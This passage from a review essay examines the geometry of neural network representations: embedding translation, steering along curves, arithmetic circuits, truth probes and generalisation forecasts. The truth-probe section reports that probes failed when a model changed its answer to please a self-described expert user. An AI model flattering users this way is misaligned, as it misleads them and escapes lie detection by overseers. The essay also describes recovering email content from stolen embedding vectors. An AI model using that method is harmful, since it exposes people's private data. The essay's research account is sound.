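- A separate network can't distinguish the translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back returns it to where it started.
- The dot products between vectors stay roughly the same after translation.

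Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether it was closer to the correct vector than to any other candidate. Some of the embedding models were built from the same type of base network and others from different types. The table gives the range of success rates across pairs of models, all trained on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia.

| Test | Candidates | Different base networks | Same base network |
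|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia passages | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% |

On the Wikipedia passages, vectors from models with the same base network matched at least 99% of the time without translation, so the results for those models are less impressive than they look. For models with different base networks, untranslated vectors almost never matched, so the method learned something substantial.

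The cosine between a translation and the correct vector reached 0.92, but even a wrong answer has a high cosine if all of a model's vectors point in similar directions. For one pair of models, vec2vec and a simpler matching method both had an average cosine of 0.83, but vec2vec found the right vector 84% of the time and the simpler method almost never did.

Successful unpaired translation shows that the overall pattern is irregular enough to identify individual points. Alignment scores can't show this, because two perfectly regular weekday rings can score perfectly even if every day is paired with the wrong one. Churchland predicted that points could be matched by their pattern in his thought experiment about unlabelled prototypes, and vec2vec confirms it for whole passages and for models with different designs. Matching the points still doesn't establish what either model's vectors are about.

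The shared pattern creates a privacy risk. Companies often store documents as embedding vectors, and someone who stole only the vectors could translate them into the space of a known model and recover some of the content. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues extracted information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 emails.

The method is less reliable than its best scores suggest. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. In one test, the success rate was 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the models but 1% with 10,000. Both sets of passages also came from the same source, so the method could rely on their similar mix of topics. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same purpose.

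The results are also weakest for networks trained on different types of data, where the Platonic hypothesis makes its boldest claim. Jha's team limit their version of the hypothesis to networks with the same type of data and the same training objective. When they translated to or from CLIP, a model trained on images together with their captions, success rates ranged from almost zero to 72%, and even this test used only text. Koepke and colleagues argue that successful matching without paired examples, including work on images and text, has come from restricted settings and doesn't scale to real collections, where pictures and captions can each have many matches.

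## Whether networks compute with the shapes found in them

Two networks could share a geometry that neither uses. GPT-2, for instance, represents the days of the week in a ring but does little better than chance at weekday arithmetic. Whether a network uses a geometry also bears on whether that geometry represents anything, because many philosophers hold that a structure represents something only if the system exploits it.

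### What an intervention has to show

Suppose a network places winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), and a later layer outputs "coat" if the first coordinate is above ½. A plot of the activations shows a ring in calendar order. But replacing spring with autumn doesn't change the output, because the network uses only the first coordinate.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) count a pattern of activity as a representation only if it passes both the reading test and the intervention test. The ring of seasons fails the intervention test, at least for spring and autumn.

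Passing both tests shows that a network uses the information, but not that it uses the shape. If a later layer treats the points for the seven days as separate labels, moving an activation vector from Monday's point to Tuesday's will change the answer whether the points form a ring or a random scatter. Evidence that the network uses the shape has to involve the order or spacing of the points. For example, researchers might find an operation in the weights that works only because of how the points are arranged, or show that positions between the points have the effects expected from the shape.

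### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed example of such an operation comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic's 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Many texts, including old emails and source code, have a maximum line width. To continue one, a model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. It has to do this from a list of tokens that doesn't include character counts.

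The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability. The researchers then averaged the activation vectors from an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone using only the probe might have concluded that the counts lay on a straight line.

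Two interventions showed that Haiku uses this information. Deleting the six dimensions made its predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the second intervention, the last line of the prompt had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The researchers replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for some other count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

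Both interventions could have worked even if the 150 counts had been scattered at random, so the evidence about shape comes from the attention heads. Each line break encodes the width of the line it ends, and these widths lie on a curve of their own. In some heads, the weights rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when few characters remain in the line.

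A simplified version shows why this requires a curve. In it, every count and width lies on a circle, at 2° per character, and the head turns the counts forward by 10°, or five characters. The table compares the resulting dot products with those from a straight line, where the dot product is the count times the width.

| Count | Line width | Characters left | Dot product, straight line | Dot product, circle |
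|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1 |
| 70 | 100 | 30 | 7,000 | 0.64 |

On the circle, the score depends only on how many characters are left. On the straight line, a wide line of text with 30 characters left scores higher than a narrow one with five left, so no single threshold works for both. Most curves that bend strongly would also fail, because no linear map slides them along themselves. A linear map can do this with Haiku's curve, which is good evidence that the model uses the arrangement of the counts as well as their identity.

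A single attention head gives only a rough estimate of how many characters are left on the line. One head, for example, can't distinguish 5 from 17, so Haiku adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

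The researchers also used the mechanism to cause a mistake. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the predicted break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports their account of the heads, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve.

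The study doesn't explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It finds that ten dictionary features, each covering a range of counts, describe the same information as the curve. The researchers regard the two descriptions as equivalent but prefer the curve because it gives a simpler account of the mechanism.

### Along the curve or straight across

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each task, they fitted one curve to each answer's average activation vector, using 64 dimensions of layer 28, and another to the model's average output probabilities. They tested positions between the average activation vectors.

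They then moved the activation vector from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Between Monday and Thursday, the curved path took the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. In some tasks, near the middle of the straight path, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer.

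To measure how natural an output p was, they found the closest distribution q on the output curve and calculated

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If q gives Monday 90% and Tuesday 10%, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday has a distance of 0.40. Each score in the table is the sum of the distances along a path, and a lower score means a more natural path. The last two columns show how closely the distances between activation vectors matched the distances along the output curve.

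| Task | Score along the curve | Score on the straight line | Correlation, distances along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They also ran the test in reverse, starting with a straight path and adjusting the activations until the outputs followed the output curve. The path bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, it matched that curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

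The method also worked on a surface. The model read a long sequence of arbitrary words whose order followed a random walk on a 5-by-5 grid. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface changed the word's row in the grid and left its column almost unchanged.

The two steering paths differ in more than shape. Along the curve, the researchers changed only the 64 dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's activation vector, but along the straight path they replaced the whole vector. This could explain some of the difference in naturalness scores. The reverse test avoids the problem because both of its paths stay within the 64 dimensions.

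The score also counts only outputs on the curve as natural, but a path through the middle of the weekday ring can be natural too. When a prompt leaves the day uncertain, the right answer can be a mixture of days, and Gupta's team found that such prompts move the activation vector towards the centre of the ring.

A third experiment used a video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley. The correlation between the two sets of distances along the curves was again 0.99, but here the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activation vectors, so some agreement was built in. The predicted pictures are better evidence, because the car moved smoothly in those from the curved path but blurred and then jumped in those from the straight one.

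Wurgaft and colleagues find the match between activations and outputs striking because the two geometries need not align. Some match is less surprising at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where little processing remains before the output. The results show that the curve is a good guide for controlling the model's answer, but they provide little evidence of how the model computed it.

### Changing a mean without changing the spread

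Straight-line steering can also change a second property unintentionally. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activation vectors formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation produced another curve.

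They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards one of 700. On the straight path, the spread of the output had grown well beyond 100 by the time its mean reached 500. Along the curve, the spread stayed much closer to 100 as the mean changed. The curve therefore matters in practice, because steering in a straight line also makes the model less certain.

An independent reproduction matched the steering results but not the reported accuracy of one method for estimating probes for values between the trained ones, even with the original code.

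When Sarfati's team added the curves for mean and spread to predict the activation vectors for new pairs of values, the predictions missed the true positions. This is evidence against the simplest way of adding manifolds, although other decompositions might work. All the experiments used numbers whose true distribution the researchers knew, and beliefs expressed in ordinary language may be harder to map.

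### Calendar arithmetic without the calendar ring

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that a model can have an obvious shape for a task but calculate with others. To answer "What month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a ring and could find the answer by turning the ring six steps.

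These methods differ in their intermediate result, because 2 and 14 fall at the same place on a ring of twelve. To find out which result the model calculated, the researchers copied part of its activation vector from the month question into an ordinary sum. The model then output 14, and it never output a month in such tests. Month questions with totals of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both totals mean September. The model output the predicted total in just over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, made the model answer "February".

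The addition happens in layer 18, at the last word of the prompt. The researchers found the month ring at the word "August", but they couldn't reliably find a ring at the last word until layers 22 to 25.

The addition does use circles, but these circles represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark had earlier found, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, that three language models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. Feucht's team found circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. On the circle for 10, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same as 144°. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14.

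Only 28 neurons carry out most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. Steering the circles also changed the model's answers as predicted, but only after the researchers made the circles many times larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* says that "the proof is in the steering" but acknowledges in a footnote that the enlargement leaves its account incomplete. The copying and switching-off experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on enlarging the circles.

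This account may explain why steering on the weekday and month rings works even if the addition doesn't use them. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month in early layers, which would change the number the model adds. Wurgaft's team changed the answer at layer 28, after the ring had reappeared. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they didn't explain how the model converts a sum of 14 to February.

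### Features that matter but take up little space

Researchers can also miss a feature that a network relies on if that feature barely affects the geometry. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

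A layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose the first neuron's activation is 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and the second neuron's is 1 or −1, depending on the hard feature. The output layer needs only the two signs, so both answers are always right. Yet the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variation in the activations, and changing it moves them three times as far as changing the hard feature does.

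The gap exists partly because networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which can spread its effects over more directions.

This can make the standard tools for studying representations misleading. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by the similarities among their activation vectors, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks could therefore get a high alignment score just because they share their easiest features.

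They give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of what is possible. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, even though the encrypted numbers have no visible pattern.

These experiments show that the size of a shape is a poor guide to its importance, but not that networks ignore their geometry. The output layer reads the hard feature from a definite direction, and the researchers confirmed in some cases that changing the feature's representation changes the answer. Manifold steering is open to the objection about size because it fits its curves only within the 64 dimensions with the most variation. The line-length study is less open to it because the researchers averaged the activation vectors by character count before they looked for the main directions.

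### The same output from different internals

Braun and colleagues found that networks can compute the same function with different internal geometries, and that a need to tolerate noise narrows the range of geometries. A network with one neuron per layer can illustrate both points. To multiply its input by 4, it can use weights of 2 and 2, or weights of 8 and ½. The output is the same, but the middle value is four times as large with the second pair. If noise adds 0.1 to every weight, the network with equal weights multiplies by 4.41 and the other by 4.86. A need to tolerate noise therefore favours equal weights, which set a particular scale for the middle value.

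One reply to the sceptics is that a geometry the function alone doesn't require may still help a network to compute reliably, although a result about linear networks can't establish this for the rings and curves in language models.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites. A small network draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. They also trained other networks by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures.

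The trained network and the Picbreeder network produced nearly identical images of a butterfly. According to *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), the trained network's activation patterns were asymmetric, varied rapidly across the image and didn't follow its main structures, while the Picbreeder network's were much more regular. Two networks can draw the same butterfly in different ways. For example, one could calculate each pixel's distance from the middle line and use a single description for both wings, while another could store the left and right wings separately.

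Kumar and colleagues call disorganised structure a fractured entangled representation, and regular structure a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that conventional training can produce the fractured kind even when the network's output is excellent. If so, researchers can't infer an orderly geometry from good performance, and finding one in Llama doesn't show that other networks with the same abilities have it.

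The butterfly is weak evidence about large models, because a network that learns a single picture gains little from reusing anything. A language model has to answer many related questions with a limited number of neurons. Llama uses the same 28 neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours, which is the opposite of a fractured representation. The mixed evidence suggests that whether a network computes with a shape depends on the shape, even within one model.

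### Changing the shape and keeping the information

Rearranging the points in a trained network can't fully settle whether the network uses their arrangement. The later layers were trained on the points' original positions, so any rearrangement will disrupt them, even if they use the points only as labels. A better test sets the arrangement during training, so that the later layers can adapt to it.

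*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes the relations among a concept's activation vectors towards a chosen shape. In a model with 53 million parameters and little arithmetic in its training data, imposing a helix on the numbers raised accuracy on new sums from 18% to 70%, averaged over training. Imposing a helix with the numbers shuffled, at the same strength, made performance worse. The shuffled helix also gives each number its own position, so the benefit must depend on the arrangement. The ordinary helix hurt multiplication, which suggests that a shape helps only if it suits the calculation.

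This experiment shows that a network can use a helix to learn addition, but not that models trained in the usual way do so. A similar experiment could test the two explanations of calendar arithmetic. Researchers could train several copies of a model, shuffling the month ring in some and the number circles in others. If the model calculates by rotating the month ring, shuffling the ring should make it much worse at month questions. If Feucht and colleagues are right, shuffling the ring should make little difference as long as the model can still convert August to 8. Shuffling the number circles should instead make the model worse at both month questions and ordinary sums. Researchers would also need to repeat the copying test on each model, because changing a shape during training could lead the model to learn a different method.

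## Whether stable geometry predicts success on new cases

Imposing a helix on a small model's representations of numbers helped it with sums that were not in its training data. Many researchers hope that the geometry produced by ordinary training has a similar benefit. For example, if a network represents truth by the same direction everywhere, a probe that learns the direction from one kind of sentence should work on others. Most tests of this idea use cases that are new to the probe, although the network may have been trained on thousands like them. Fewer studies use cases that are new to the network itself, which are a harder test.

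### Four pedestrian crossings

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use two measures of generality. For cross-condition generalisation, they train a linear probe to read a variable under some conditions, test it under others, and average over the possible ways of choosing the conditions. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that connect the variable's values under different conditions. They call a variable abstract if these scores are higher than randomly placed points would produce.

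In *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, Courellis (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who needs to know which side of the road people drive on. Suppose three neurons represent four crossings in one of three arrangements.

| | Square | Bent square | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-driving, city | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Right-driving, city | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 2) |
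| Left-driving, country | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Right-driving, country | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Cosine between the left-to-right arrows in city and country | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| City probe's scores for the two country crossings | 0 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| City probe's threshold | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

In all three arrangements, the first neuron gives the driving side and the second separates city from country, so a probe trained on all four crossings can read either variable. The city probe is trained on only the two city crossings. Its weights are the arrow between them, and its threshold is halfway along it. This probe also works in the country for the square and the bent square, but in the scrambled arrangement it gives both country crossings the same score. There, its weights include the third neuron, which varies with driving side in the city but has the opposite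 relation to it in the country.

The scrambled points are all equally far apart, roughly as random positions would be in a space with many dimensions. A linear probe can separate any two corners of the bent square from the other two, but it cannot separate opposite corners of the flat square from the rest. A representation can therefore support both generalisation and a wide range of other distinctions.

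Both measures depend on the choice of coordinates. Halving the third axis turns the scrambled arrangement into the bent square, and the city probe then succeeds. Only exactly parallel arrows stay parallel under every affine map.

### Monkeys, patients and digits

Bernardi's team recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. For each of four images, the monkeys had to either release a button or keep holding it, and only some correct responses earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on the images they had not yet seen since the change, so they had inferred that the rules had changed.

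Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be split into equal halves in 35 ways. Linear probes could decode most of these splits in each of the three brain areas, but very few of the splits passed the cross-condition test. Just before an image appeared, the current set of rules and the value of the previous reward passed the test in all three areas. Just afterwards, a probe in one prefrontal area could decode the current rules with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance.

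The cross-condition score for the rules was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary probe accuracy also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07, but its margin of error was much larger and the drop was not significant. The contrast Bernardi and colleagues draw between the two measures is therefore weak evidence that the geometry matters more than the information.

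In one experiment, a network learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Probes on its last hidden layer could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly, but only the two splits it had learned to report passed the cross-condition test. The test can therefore identify what a network was trained to do when ordinary probes can't.

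Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded 2,694 neurons in 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains and did a similar task. The hippocampus represented the current rules abstractly in sessions where patients inferred that the rules had changed, but not in sessions where they failed to. Some patients began to infer the change only after a break of about four minutes in which the researchers explained the structure of the task, and the geometry appeared in their recordings too. This makes it less likely that the geometry is a by-product of long practice, although it doesn't show that the geometry caused the inference.

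*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compared how strongly individual neurons distinguished two contexts with one set of stimuli and with another. Across neurons, the correlation between the two measures was −0.15 at first, which was not significant, and 0.37 after learning.

A representation can also generalise to a new case with its direction reversed. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, researchers trained a probe to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. When tested on the positions of prey, it scored 0.73 for the prey the person had chosen to chase and 0.32 for the prey they had not chosen, where 0.5 is chance. A score that far below chance means that the probe's direction still distinguishes the two sides, but with left and right reversed. The researchers count this as generalisation, although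 the probe gives the wrong answer most of the time for the unchosen prey.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar sentences

Probes for truth in language models can reverse in the same way. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that truth probes carried over between topics and sentence structures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) point out in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this work covered only factual statements and selected layers. They trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one.

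From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", they scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. This would happen if the probes had learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, which indicates truth in plain statements but falsehood in negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences worked on both kinds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

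Adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the truth directions for simple facts. The new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, and the old probes' scores dropped sharply in some layers. Probes trained with different versions of the question agreed closely with each other. The question may therefore make the model evaluate the statement instead of just processing its text.

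Statements that require several steps were harder still. A probe trained on statements about the number of cities in lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present in a different direction. The failures on arithmetic with two or three operations are harder to interpret, because Poulis and colleagues did not check how well the model itself could do those sums.

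In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used the larger Llama 3.3 70B and found much better transfer. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The logical statements mixed conditionals, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", with other forms of inference.

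The probes almost completely failed in two other settings, scoring about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they violated the request. The first failure is more worrying for anyone who wants a lie detector. The second is partly a matter of definition, since a probe that tracks whether statements are true should disagree with those labels.

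A single probe trained on all the settings together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one setting fails to find it. But the probe's training covered every setting, so its success doesn't show that it would work on another kind of lie. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes on tasks left out of training, for a related variable, whether a model's own answer is correct. Probes trained on every task except one did substantially worse on the excluded task.

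### Why cosines between probes mislead

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on three tests in five small open models. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero, which the paper describes as near-perpendicular. Low cosines alone are weak evidence that the directions won't transfer, because an ordinary cosine gives directions in which the activations hardly vary as much weight as those in which they vary a lot.

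Ying's team therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the new setting:

similarity of probes u and v = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their weighted similarity is 91/109, or about 0.83. The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' readings. Rewriting the layer in other coordinates doesn't change this correlation, as long as the probes change to match.

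Across pairs of truth datasets, the weighted similarity between the old probe and one trained on the new data accounted for 98% of the variation in the old probe's success. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found similar results for other models and for tasks unrelated to truth, and explain why the relation is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average readings for true and false statements, divided by the spread within each group. If the readings follow a normal distribution and the two groups are well separated by the best probe, then

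AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and weighted similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For s = 0, 1 and 2, the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92, and the similarity is 0, 0.45 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The similarity explains transfer but can't be used to predict it, because calculating the similarity requires labelled examples from the new setting. Anyone who has those examples could just test the old probe on them.

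Steering the model along directions specific to one kind of truth increased its confidence in correct answers, but steering along the most general direction slightly reduced its performance.

### From one language to another

Languages offer another test, because the same idea can appear in different words. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) covers a difficult case, since figures of speech often don't translate. It found that steering directions estimated in different languages shared effective components, across four models and six languages. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a similar overlap within a single vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for international agreements promotes "agree" and "joint" but also "gemeins", the beginning of several German words for things held in common.

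Some vectors should transfer only to certain new cases. A vector that represents Spanish, for example, should work on any task in Spanish but not on tasks in Swahili. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found roughly this pattern. Language vectors calculated from a test of sentence inference raised scores on a mathematics test from 73.6 to 77.0, slightly more than vectors calculated from the mathematics test itself. But most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers swapped languages.

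| Vector added | Average score |
|---|---|
| The language's own | 65.9 |
| The nearest other language's | 63.6 |
| Random | 62.4 |
| The most distant language's | 62.1 |

### New combinations of familiar attributes

A person who knows what red things and violins look like can recognise a red violin at first sight. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what geometry would let a linear probe do the same. They require probes trained on any suitable subset of attribute combinations to classify all the others correctly, and to assign the same probabilities as one another to any given image. For attributes with two values and a standard training method, they prove that these requirements force each activation vector to be a sum of one vector per attribute, and that changing different attributes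 must move the activation vector in perpendicular directions.

The square of pedestrian crossings satisfies this. Changing the driving side always adds (2, 0, 0), and moving to the country always adds (0, 2, 0). The bent square doesn't satisfy it, but a probe that learns from any three of its crossings and places its boundary as far from them as possible still classifies the fourth correctly. The bent square fails only the second requirement, because different sets of three crossings produce probes with different weights. Getting new combinations right therefore doesn't require exactly additive, perpendicular codes. The proof requires identical probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation.

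Current image models only partly fit the pattern. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of one vector per attribute explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between changes in different attributes was about 0.1, versus 0.32 in an untrained network.

Models that fitted an additive structure better were also more accurate on combinations held back from the probe. This is good evidence that additive structure and generalisation go together, but it isn't a forecast, because the fit was calculated from images of all the combinations, including those held back. The theory also covers only lists of attributes, not relations such as which of two objects is on top.

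### Ignoring too much

A probe works on new cases if the representation stays the same when irrelevant things change. But the representation can also stay the same when relevant things change. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that it was possible to alter what almost any image depicted without changing a network's hidden activations. The paper attributes this partly to the standard training objective, which doesn't push a network to use every relevant clue. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can do well by detecting only the grass.

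Engineers often train classifiers to keep the same answer when an image's pixels change slightly. This is meant to reduce oversensitivity, but it can make classifiers more likely to ignore changes that matter. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that classifiers trained this way were more likely than ordinary ones to miss small changes that altered the correct answer.

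In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such blind spots by synthesising metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system treats as equivalent. These inputs produced the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound, but people often could not recognise them. A network's representation can therefore stay stable under changes that make an input unrecognisable to people. All three studies used networks from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how current models would do.

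### Forecasting before the test

A real forecast has to use only what is available before the new cases arrive. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, attempted one for image classifiers, using quantities from the theory of manifold capacity. Each category forms a cloud of activation vectors. Suppose someone projects the clouds onto fewer and fewer randomly chosen dimensions, and stops at the smallest number for which a flat boundary can still separate them at least half the time. Manifold capacity is the number of categories divided by that number of dimensions, and it equals

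utility × (1 + 1/radius²) / dimension

The radius is a cloud's spread relative to the distance of its centre, and the dimension is the number of directions in which it spreads, measured mainly from the points that matter for separating the categories. Utility lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 if training squeezes each cloud to a point. With a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, reducing the dimension from 10 to 5 doubles the capacity from 0.18 to 0.36, so the known categories are easier to separate when their clouds spread in fewer directions.

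Chou's team trained many networks on CIFAR-10, all with 88% to 95% accuracy on new photographs from the same categories. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its activations for categories it had never seen. Networks usually did better on these new categories if their clouds of activations for the original categories had a higher dimension and utility. This fits the work on excessive invariance, since a network that compresses these clouds too much may discard details that it needs for new categories.

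They then applied this rule to published networks. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers 20 designs in two versions each, and the newer version is always more accurate on ImageNet. Using only ImageNet photographs, they predicted which version would do better on nine other collections. The rule produced a clear prediction for 14 designs, and 92 of the resulting 126 predictions (73%) were right. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all 20 designs.

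This is a genuine prediction, because the rule came from different networks and used no data from the new collections. But the comparison with ImageNet accuracy makes it look stronger than it is. The rule favoured the older version in 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older version would have been right 85 times out of 126. The rule did better than that only because of the one remaining design, where it favoured the newer version and was right on eight of the nine collections. It was right in 80 of 99 predictions for convolutional networks, but only 12 of 27 for vision transformers.

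Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the rule applies only to networks that have already learned their original task about equally well, because untrained networks have clouds of very high dimension and generalise badly. They also acknowledge that it doesn't extend to familiar categories in blurred or noisy photographs, for which ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. They leave language models to later work.
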